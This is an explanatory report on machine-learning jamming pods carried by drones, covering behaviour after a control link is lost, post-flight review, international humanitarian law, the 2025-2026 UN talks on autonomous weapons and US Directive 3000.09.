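The pod's own noise may also drown out the command. Engineers could make the pod stop jamming for 50 milliseconds in every second to listen for messages, perhaps during the same pauses it uses to check on the radar. The command would then get through within about a second, but a radar that sends a pulse every millisecond would receive unjammed echoes from about 50 pulses during each pause. The command also needs a code that proves its origin, or an opponent could send it.

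Stopping the jamming can endanger strike aircraft that rely on it, because the radar may detect them as soon as the noise ends. A supervisor therefore has to know who depends on the pod. Moving the jamming off the disputed frequency may be better than ending it, so the pod needs a command for that as well as one to stop.

### When the control link fails

Hills, a banking aircraft or jamming by either side can cut the control link. Until it returns, nobody can approve a new target or stop a mistake, so people have to decide before take-off what the pod will do if it loses the link.

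The pod first needs a rule for deciding when it has lost contact with the ground station. Suppose the station sends a short message every two seconds, and each has a 10% chance of not arriving. If the pod treats three missing messages in a row as a loss of contact, it will raise a false alarm about 1.6 times per hour. With five, it will do so only about once in 60 hours, but it will take roughly four seconds longer to notice a real loss. These figures assume that messages fail independently, but a long turn by the aircraft could block several in a row.

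| Behaviour after loss of contact | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop transmitting | No jamming continues without supervision | An opponent can end the jamming by cutting the link |
| Continue within limits | Aircraft that rely on the jamming keep their protection | Nobody can correct a wrong target until contact returns or the time limit expires |
| Return towards base | The aircraft may regain contact and survive | The protection moves away, and a transmitter left on could jam friendly receivers |

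If the pod always goes silent when it loses its control link, an opponent can stop it by jamming the link, without having to defeat the pod's jamming techniques. If the pod always continues, the opponent can cut the link and then switch on a decoy on a frequency that civilians also use, knowing that no supervisor can intervene.

Planners can combine the options. A pod that loses contact could keep jamming the radars a person had already approved, accept no new targets, and after three minutes stop transmitting and turn back. In three minutes, strike aircraft flying at 250 metres per second cover 45 kilometres, which may take them out of the radar's reach. The right period depends on how long other aircraft need cover. If nobody else depends on the pod, stopping immediately is safer, because further jamming would protect only the drone and risk harming other users of the spectrum.

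"Continue within limits" also depends on an accurate estimate of the aircraft's position. Jamming that cuts the control link may also disrupt satellite navigation. If the estimate then drifts by 1 kilometre every 10 minutes, the error could reach 3 kilometres after half an hour. The software would have to shrink the permitted area by that margin, or stop transmitting once the error became too large.

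Continuing to jam after losing contact is riskier if the pod learns on board, because its model could change while nobody can intervene. Engineers can have the pod freeze the model's parameters when it loses contact. This preserves the model that was running under supervision, including any errors it had already learned.

### Reviewing the recording

After the aircraft lands, analysts can spend hours examining what the operator had only seconds to judge. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have spectrum staff collect mission reports, after-action reports and reports of interference. They also want the teams that assess the results of attacks to include, or have access to, someone trained in electronic warfare who can judge whether the jamming succeeded. Reviewers can use this material to distinguish between errors that looked the same during the flight, such as the classifier mislabelling the radar,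 the software choosing a poor technique or the operator approving too wide an area.

The pod has to store the right data for this. In a dense environment, pulse records fill about 7 gigabytes per hour, or 41 gigabytes in a six-hour flight. Raw samples of just 50 megahertz of spectrum would fill more than 4 terabytes over the same six hours. Engineers could keep all the pulse records but save raw samples only for the 10 seconds around each decision to transmit, which would take up about 100 gigabytes for 50 decisions.

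Reviewers also need to know what information the software and the person had. For AI-recommended strikes, The Cove suggests recording the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. A jamming record would also need the technique, the limits in force, the approval and the state of the control link. If the pod learned in flight, the model's name isn't enough, because its parameters may have been different at each decision. Saving them after every change takes little storage for a small network, since one million parameters at 8 bits each take up a megabyte.

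The largest gap in the recordings comes from aircraft that don't return. If 2 drones out of 20 are shot down, analysts lack full recordings of the two flights in which the jamming is most likely to have failed, and a model retrained on the other 18 will learn mainly from missions that went well. Sending a 200-byte summary of each decision during the flight would preserve some of the evidence. At one decision per second, this takes only 1.6 kilobits per second, although the link may fail in the last minutes before the aircraft is lost.

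## Whether jamming needs the same human control as a missile under international law

The law of armed conflict requires a force to check the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians before it fires a missile. It is less clear whether the same duties apply before it jams a radar, and how much of that decision it may leave to a pod's software. The main treaties on the conduct of war contain no rules specific to jamming, so lawyers apply the general rules on attacks and consider how the jamming affects people.

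### The case for lighter control

Jamming is much easier to undo than a missile strike. If a search radar's antenna turns once every 10 seconds, its crew can have a clean picture again 10 seconds after the noise stops. An operator who realises that the pod is jamming the wrong radar can limit the mistake to a minute or so. A missile that hits the wrong radar may kill the radar's crew.

An air force can often either jam a radar with noise or destroy it with a missile that homes in on its signal. Only the missile is likely to kill the radar's operators. If both needed the same approvals, commanders would have one less reason to choose jamming, the less harmful option.

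Speed matters most when an aircraft is protecting itself, because human approval may come too late. Many military aircraft can already release flares automatically when a sensor detects a missile. It would be odd to require more deliberation before jamming a missile's guidance radar for a few seconds.

### The case for equal control

Jamming can cause harm that remains after the transmission ends. If it blocks an emergency radio channel for a minute, a call for help may not get through. If it blinds a city's air defences for three minutes, the crews may fail to shoot down a missile that arrives in that time.

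Jamming can also reach far more people than a warhead. The pod in the earlier example, flying at 6,000 metres, has a line of sight to receivers across more than 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Poland. Limited power and a directional antenna shrink the affected area, but the operator can't see which people in that area rely on the jammed frequency.

A third danger is that the other side responds to jamming by opening fire. Air raids often begin with jamming, so a crew whose radar screen fills with noise can't easily tell harassment from the start of a raid. Suppose one in twenty such episodes on a tense border precedes a strike. The crew would be wrong to fire in 19 of them, but may lose its missile battery if it waits in the other one. If software started the jamming by mistake, the crew would have no way of knowing.

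Finally, a pod can pass its identification of a radar to other aircraft. If the classifier labels a harmless radar as hostile, jamming it is usually a recoverable mistake, but another aircraft may receive the same label and fire a missile at the radar.

Supporters and opponents of lighter human control over jamming mostly have different situations in mind. The argument for lighter control is strong for jamming a military radar in open battle, which is clearly less harmful than destroying it, but weak where civilians share the frequency, where no fighting has started, or where the pod passes its signal classification to a weapon. The degree of control should therefore depend on who and what the jamming is likely to affect, not simply on the use of radio energy instead of explosives.

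### What interference has done to civilians

The best-documented civilian harm comes from interference with satellite navigation. The Swedish Transport Agency counted 55 reports of such interference with aircraft in 2023 and 733 between January and late August 2025, about three a day. Swedish authorities traced the source to Russian territory. Greater awareness among pilots may explain part of this thirteenfold increase, but probably not all of it.

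Satellite navigation is easy to disrupt because the signals are so weak. In open air, the power that reaches a simple antenna is

P_received = P_transmitted × (λ / 4πd)²

where λ is the wavelength and d the distance. The main civil GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 centimetres. A 10-watt jammer 100 kilometres away delivers about 1,600 times as much power as the GPS satellite, which is more than 20,000 kilometres away. Receivers can extract the satellite's coded signal from stronger noise, but at this ratio many civil receivers would struggle to find it.

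Most affected flights continue safely on other instruments, but the risk grows when an airport has no alternative to GPS. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because the approach there relied on GPS, and the airline suspended the route for a month. In March 2025 the UN agencies for aviation, telecommunications and shipping jointly expressed grave concern about the interference and urged states to keep conventional navigation aids as a backup.

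Interference has also disrupted communications. In 2024 the Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use, considered complaints from several European countries about interference with their satellites. In one incident, viewers of a children's television channel saw images of the war in Ukraine. The board found that the interference appeared to come from ground stations in Russia and called on Russia to stop it.

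The effect of jamming can be hard to isolate, as in the deadliest recent case. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost satellite navigation near Grozny in southern Russia, failed to land there and later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. The missiles explain the damage, but the interference also made it harder to fly in already dangerous airspace.

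These cases show the effects of jamming, but none of the official findings above attributes the interference to a machine-learning pod or an unmanned aircraft. Fixed transmitters on the ground can produce all of these effects. Most of the cases also concern satellite navigation, which a pod that jams only radars at 9,000 megahertz would not affect. The cases are good evidence that frequency limits matter, but they can't show how well software would keep a pod within them.

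### When jamming counts as an attack

The strictest duties apply to "attacks". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A force therefore can't avoid these rules by describing its jamming as self-protection, but it is harder to say whether jamming is an act of violence at all.

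Lawyers generally judge whether an act is an attack by whether its consequences are violent. Releasing poison gas is an attack even though nothing explodes. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial study by a group of legal experts, applies the same idea to cyber operations. It defines a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

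The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, argued in its 2019 position paper on cyber operations that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack even without physical destruction. But in its 2015 report on contemporary conflicts, the ICRC noted that jamming radio communications or television broadcasts has traditionally not counted as an attack.

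The two statements are compatible if disabling means more than interrupting. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* similarly treats temporary or reversible effects, such as brief interference with communications, as signs that a cyber operation is not an attack. By analogy, jamming a search radar with noise for 20 minutes is not an attack, because the radar works normally afterwards.

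Using the same pod can count as an attack under international law in other circumstances. Burning out a receiver with a high-power transmission can qualify because it damages an object. Jamming the only landing aid at an airport in fog is also likely to be an attack if the operator can foresee a crash.

Jamming that supports a strike is the most important case for air forces. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the example of a cyber operation that disables a target's defences before a conventional strike. Its experts treat the operation as part of the attack, so the rules on attacks apply to it in full. If the same reasoning applies to jamming, a drone that jams a radar so that bombers can pass takes part in an attack, even though its own effect is temporary. That would cover much of what these pods are for. However, no treaty explicitly extends this reasoning from cyber operations to jamming.

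An attack under Article 49 also differs from an "armed attack" under the UN Charter, which gives a state the right to defend itself by force. Jamming a border radar with noise may be neither, but the state whose radar is jammed judges that for itself, possibly within minutes.

### Duties below the threshold

For attacks, Article 57 of the Protocol requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Only death, injury and damage to civilian objects count as harm in this comparison. Losing mobile phone service for an hour does not count, but deaths that result because people can't call an ambulance may count if planners can foresee them.

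Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, so it applies even to jamming that does not amount to an attack. For a pod, constant care plausibly includes checking which civil services use a frequency, setting the lowest useful power and watching for reports of interference. Article 48 also requires forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. The American manual likewise advises that a cyber operation that is not an attack should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience.

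Other treaties protect radio communication and civil aviation. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union leaves states free to run military radio installations, but these must, as far as possible, follow the rules on distress calls and harmful interference. The Chicago Convention requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for military aircraft, though it leaves them freedom of action in war.

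None of these duties requires a person to approve each transmission. People can take the required care before take-off by setting the frequency, area and time limits described earlier. But the care must be constant, so a force that receives reports of blocked distress calls and cannot stop the pod would find it hard to claim that it met this duty.

### Reviewing software that changes

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The phrase covers more than weapons, so the duty probably extends to a jamming pod. The article doesn't prescribe a method of review. It also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom know whether a state has reviewed a particular pod. States that haven't joined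 the Protocol, including the United States and Turkey, are not bound by Article 36, though they may review weapons for other reasons.

The review assumes that operators will use the same weapon the reviewers examined. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews, states should repeat them when they modify a weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons by a UN group of government experts, is more detailed. Under the draft, states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

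The size of a change to a trained model is a poor guide to its impact. In the earlier example of forgetting, a change to only two numbers led the classifier to start labelling a civil radar hostile, which is plainly significant. In a large network, engineers could alter a million parameters without changing any label in a test set.

A workable review would therefore test the pod's behaviour on a set of recorded signals, including civil radars. Lawyers and engineers could agree on the set and on a maximum false-alarm rate for each type of signal. An update that stays within these limits could go ahead under the existing review, but exceeding any limit would require a new review. This would fit the US Air Force's goal of releasing emergency updates within 24 hours, since the lawyers would have done most of their work beforehand. The tests would still miss errors on signals that nobody had recorded.

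On-board learning leaves no time to review a change before the pod uses it. A state could require a frozen model, or review the learning method together with limits that the model can't change. Reviewing the method and limits would not establish whether the pod will identify targets correctly.

Under the experts' draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It is unclear whether this would cover a classifier that changes its own categories. Suppose an operator authorises jamming of radar type A, and the model then learns to classify more signals as type A. The wording of the authorisation is unchanged, but the pod now jams radars that it would have left alone at take-off. It would be sensible to interpret this as a change to the mission.

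The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later replaced "substantially" with "material" because he found the older word ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript of the 3 September 2026 meeting. The new word doesn't give engineers a measurable limit either. The draft is about lethal weapons, so it is at most a model for a pod that only jams.

### How the UN talks define their subject

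The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It exempts blinding that is incidental to the lawful military use of lasers, including against optical equipment. The convention can therefore cover a weapon that fires no projectile, but this ban is based on injury to people and does not rule out disrupting their equipment.

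The December 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in these tasks. These functions were contentious, and *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that the experts discussed ICRC wording for them on the last day of their September 2025 session. In den Bosch explained in a March 2026 United Nations transcript that he put "identify" back into the draft because several delegations considered identifying and selecting to be separate phases. Pods often identify targets even when a person selects them.

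Another clause in the draft prevents states from excluding a lethal weapon just because they use it to damage objects or injure people without killing anyone. Jamming usually causes no death, injury or damage. The draft doesn't define "weapon" or "engage", so it is unclear whether transmitting noise at a radar counts as engaging it.

Shortly before the experts adopted their final report, at a session that ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, the chair read out how the group understood the description. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the description depends on what a system is capable of, not on its purpose or main function. He added that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement. This suggests that the final wording specifies a manner of engagement, such as lethal force, which would exclude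 a pod that can only jam.

The chair also explained that a system falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target or a specific group, such as one formation. The system is included if they choose only a category and the software decides which objects within it to engage. Approving action against every radar of one type within an area of 40 by 60 kilometres is a choice of category.

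The table below applies the December draft and the chair's explanations to possible combinations. States have not ruled on any of these cases.

| System | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pod that can only jam | Outside | It can't use lethal force |
| A transmitter that burns out receivers | Disputed | It damages objects but isn't built to kill |
| A drone with a jammer and missiles that its software can fire | Inside, even on a flight where it only jams | The description depends on capability |
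| A pod whose labels direct another aircraft's missile, with no person choosing | Inside, if the two form one integrated system | Together they identify, select and engage |
| The same pod and missile, with a person choosing one radar | Outside | A person determines the specific target |

The drone in the third row resembles Helsing's planned jamming aircraft, which would have room for missiles to attack air defences. Helsing hasn't announced that software could fire these missiles without human involvement.

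The answer for the fourth row depends largely on how closely the parts have to be connected. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, Russia asked for a description that also covers systems whose targeting and attacking elements are in separate units. France read the text in the same way. Although the two states disagree about much else, both would include a listening pod that sends targeting data to a missile carrier.

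### Where states disagree

States disagree most about the word "lethal". In the August debate, Russia wanted the description to require the death of a person, and India and the United States proposed adding "with lethal force". China wanted to limit the description to systems designed to kill people. France objected that humanitarian law does not define lethality, and wanted to include systems that damage objects. Switzerland warned that a test based on design would shift attention from what a system can do to what its maker says it is for. The Swiss objection is persuasive for aircraft with exchangeable equipment, since a drone built to jam could carry a missile on its next flight.

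Britain's delegate argued in August that people, not systems, exercise judgement and legal agency. He supported the phrase "control and human judgement" and preferred to keep the talks within the CCW. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties that day, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Britain was not among them, and it had not joined a similar statement a year earlier, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by the campaign group Article 36. The British delegate didn't mention jamming in the debate, but his argument implies that the commander remains responsible for a pod's mistakes regardless of the software's output.

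Turkey, which makes the ANTIDOT jamming pods, came closest to defending automatic self-protection. On 4 September it stated for the record that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control. In August it had said that autonomous systems may have to defend themselves against electronic warfare when communications fail. These statements concern lethal weapons, but their reasoning applies even more easily to a jammer.

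Brazil wanted people to determine the time and circumstances of an engagement as well as the target. It was concerned that circumstances could change while a weapon waited over an area, possibly for hours, after a person had chosen its target. A long-endurance drone with a jamming pod raises the same problem, because a civil ship or aircraft may enter the area long after the operator has approved the jamming.

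States also differ on whether they need new rules. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies and that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. China welcomed the report and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone.

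The report from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons was weaker than the earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the deletions, which include references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are serious losses for learned classifiers, because a state can hardly review a changing model without some measure of how predictable and reliable it is. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States in particular. All 128 parties nevertheless accepted the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

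### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November to decide what to do with the report. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one.

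The wording weakened on the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal at about two in the morning to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for an organisation that supports a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told him. Anews confirms the result but not each step.

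The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single state can still block a binding text. The ICRC pointed to a larger majority outside the CCW, the 163 states that had voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October to call for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly could adopt a treaty without Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind states that refused to join. It could also define its subject anew, which would reopen the question of whether a pod that only jams is covered.

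## How United States policy on autonomous weapons treats jammers

American forces have a national policy on autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the UN talks. The Department of Defense issued it as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Both versions cover "non-kinetic" force, so they can apply to a weapon that fires nothing. The UN draft probably doesn't cover such weapons. However, jammers appear to be exempt from the directive's strictest procedure, a review by senior officials. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without approval from Congress.

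### The revision due in September 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year. On 24 July, Tan (2026) still treated the update as pending in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported the department's latest plans for unmanned forces in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* without mentioning a revised directive.

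The department therefore doesn't appear to have published a revision by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have approved one privately. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The 2023 directive is the latest public text but may no longer be in force.

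### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, differs only in specifying a "human" operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it.

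The definition of an autonomous weapon system does not depend on machine learning. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) cites a defense official who said that not all autonomous weapon systems would use AI. A pod can therefore count as autonomous even if it uses only a simple lookup table, and using a neural network does not necessarily make it autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank selected targets and decide when to fire. A specific target group must be a discrete set, such as one formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a particular model. The chair of the UN experts made the same distinction in September 2026.

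Under the directive, the pod in the earlier example would be autonomous, because a person approved jamming one type of search radar in a set area for 20 minutes but left the software to pick the individual radars. Many older self-protection jammers would also be autonomous, if they count as weapon systems at all, because engineers load the radar types before take-off and the equipment responds to whichever ones appear. Even the jamming receiver that the US Army tested in 1958 would fit the definition.

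Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It can't require a person to approve every engagement, since the directive also sets out how officials may approve weapons that select their own targets. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not ban any particular weapon system.

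People can therefore exercise judgment before the flight, for example by choosing the area, the period and the type of radar. The 2023 version requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions, whereas the 2012 version mentioned only time. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must stop or get further input from the operator.

### Testing and senior review

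All weapons under the directive need realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. For a jammer, that would mean testing against a radar that reacts to the jamming. Operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must also train operators and arrange a legal review.

Changes made after a weapon enters service need enough testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a requirement to test whether engineers can quickly reprogram AI software with new data. This requirement is relevant to electronic warfare pods because their threat libraries go out of date.

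The directive has no specific rule for on-board learning, so a pod could run a version that nobody has tested. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees testing of major weapons, would have to decide whether tests of the learning method and its limits were enough.

Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

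Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, limits engagements in time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence from completed tests, including proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

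The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but a separate clause still requires the services to arrange a legal review.

### Two kinds of exemption

Some systems fall outside the directive altogether. Other weapons are exempt only from senior review and must still meet the requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review. Both kinds of exemption changed between the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and the 2023 text.

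| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt from senior review, "such as some forms of electronic attack" | Exempt from senior review, with no mention of electronic attack |
| Unarmed platforms | Outside the directive if unmanned | Outside the directive, with or without a crew |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | No separate exclusion | Outside the directive |
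| Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles | No specific exemption | Exempt from senior review if they select only equipment as targets |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms after loss of communications | Must not select new targets by themselves | No separate rule |

The exemption for non-kinetic force applies to weapons used "in accordance with" the Department of Defense's policy on non-lethal weapons. In 2012 that policy was *Policy for Non-Lethal Weapons* (1996). The 2023 version of the autonomous weapons policy refers to its replacement, *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), which doesn't apply to jamming, radio-frequency countermeasures, electromagnetic deception or electronic warfare reprogramming. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* also notes that the 2013 policy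 excludes electronic warfare capabilities.

An autonomous jammer is thus exempt from senior review if its use complies with the non-lethal weapons policy, which doesn't apply to jammers. On a lenient reading, a jammer meets this condition automatically because the policy places no requirements on jammers. On a strict reading, the exemption covers only weapons that the policy governs, so it might cover a microwave device that stops a vehicle's engine but not a pod that jams a radar.

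The lenient reading is more convincing. The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The chart's only condition on this point is that the weapon apply nothing but non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and it doesn't mention the non-lethal weapons policy. The strict reading would also require three of the department's most senior officials to approve a device that jams a radar for a few minutes, while exempting one that disables an engine. Still, the department deleted the one phrase that clearly supported the lenient reading, and the directive doesn't explain why.

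The deletion also makes it less clear whether a jammer is a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the department's military dictionary. The wording of the 2012 exemption showed that the department regarded some electronic attack as force that a weapon system could apply. Without that phrase, a programme manager could argue that a drone carrying only a jamming pod is unarmed and that the directive's duties don't apply to it. The argument is weak for a pod built to disable air defences, since the directive still covers non-kinetic force, but the 2023 text doesn't rule it out.

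Another change to the wording favours closer control. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements". The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, covered the use of force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that were not the intended targets. The 2023 definition no longer requires damage. Jamming a civil radar by mistake usually damages nothing, so it probably fell outside the 2012 definition but probably falls within the 2023 one, if jamming counts as force.

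### Three pods under the 2023 text

The table assumes that a transmitting pod is a weapon system and that the lenient reading of the exemption is correct.

| What the pod does | Is it covered by the directive? | Main duties under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens and reports, on an unarmed aircraft | No | None | No |
| Jams radars that an operator has selected | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Human judgment, testing, training, legal review, clear controls | No |
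| Selects and jams radars itself | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | The same | No |

**A pod that only listens** applies no force. If it flies on an unarmed drone and sends its findings to analysts, the directive doesn't apply, however much machine learning the classifier uses. Other rules may still require testing.

That changes if the pod becomes part of a weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes equipment that identifies possible targets and points them out to an operator. If an operator uses the pod's reports to select a radar as a missile's target, the pod and the missile may together count as a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the missile carrier attacks whatever the pod labels hostile, with no operator selecting the target, the combined system is autonomous and uses explosive force. It would need senior review unless it fell under one of the exemptions for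 supervised defence. Officials could miss this if they assessed the pod separately.

Suppose an operator sees three radars on a map and selects two for a pod to jam. The pod's software can choose the jamming technique, time its transmissions and follow the radars as they change frequency. The pod is still semi-autonomous because it doesn't add targets. It is exempt from senior review, but officials should document why it is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

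A pod is semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to select targets itself. If engineers program it to look for new radars whenever the control link fails, it does not qualify, even if that mode is seldom used. The 2012 version of the directive explicitly prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from selecting new targets after losing communications. Under the 2023 version, such a pod simply counts as autonomous, and it may still avoid the senior review through the exemption for non-kinetic force.

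A pod that selects and jams radars itself meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. On the lenient reading, the department can develop and field it without approval from the senior officials. The pod would still be subject to the directive, and would need realistic tests, limits on time and area, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

On the strict reading, whether a pod needs senior review depends on its mission. A pod that jams a missile's guidance radar to protect its own drone could still avoid review under the 2023 exemption for defending unmanned vehicles, if an operator can intervene. A similar exemption covers the defence of crewed aircraft against attacks that leave little time to respond. A pod that jams a distant search radar to open a route for bombers would need senior review, because neither exemption clearly covers jamming when no attack is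 under way against the aircraft it protects.

The exemption covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, so if the drone also carried a missile and the same software selected its targets, the missile wouldn't be exempt. Regional commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption.

### The dispute over faster fielding

Trump's memorandum made this technical directive politically contentious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy, accuses it of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

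Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He worried that a rushed update could weaken testing or reduce people's ability to exercise judgment, leading to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. He also warned that an opponent might deliberately trigger such an incident, and that host countries could then restrict American bases or flights over their territory.

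His six questions covered safeguards against friendly fire, protection of civilians in host countries, manipulation by opponents and briefings for allies. He asked for answers by 26 June. The letter does not mention electronic warfare, but the concern about manipulation also applies to jammers, since a decoy could draw their jamming onto a civilian frequency.

Supporters of faster fielding argue that slow approval also puts forces at risk. The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg saw says the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

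Hegseth has set up Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare, which Vincent reports should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want exercises and combat results to determine which systems the department buys in large numbers. In their October letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Such testing could expose failures that laboratory tests would miss. Combat results can be ambiguous for a jammer, though, because a radar that stops transmitting may not have lost its target.

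The department's guidance on counter-drone weapons comes closest to electronic warfare, since jamming is a common way to stop small drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the guidance aims to reform historically lengthy approval processes. According to the Pentagon's summary, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, complete most legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and look for ways to speed up permission to use frequencies. The guidance concerns defence against drones, so it doesn't settle how the department should approve a jamming pod carried by one.

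The case for speed is strong for pods, because an outdated threat library can lead to the loss of an aircraft. But if autonomous jammers are already exempt from senior review, abolishing that review would save little time. The larger delays come from writing and testing updates, which experts told Vedula and colleagues can take many months. Cutting tests would save more time but remove the main protection the directive still provides for these systems. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds.

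### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing much of the directive into law. Its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, completed on 10 June, largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted their text. According to Liang, the draft supports the military's use of autonomous weapons while requiring "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

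The draft tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If these rules covered jammers, a pod that kept transmitting after losing its control link might break them, because nobody could intervene.

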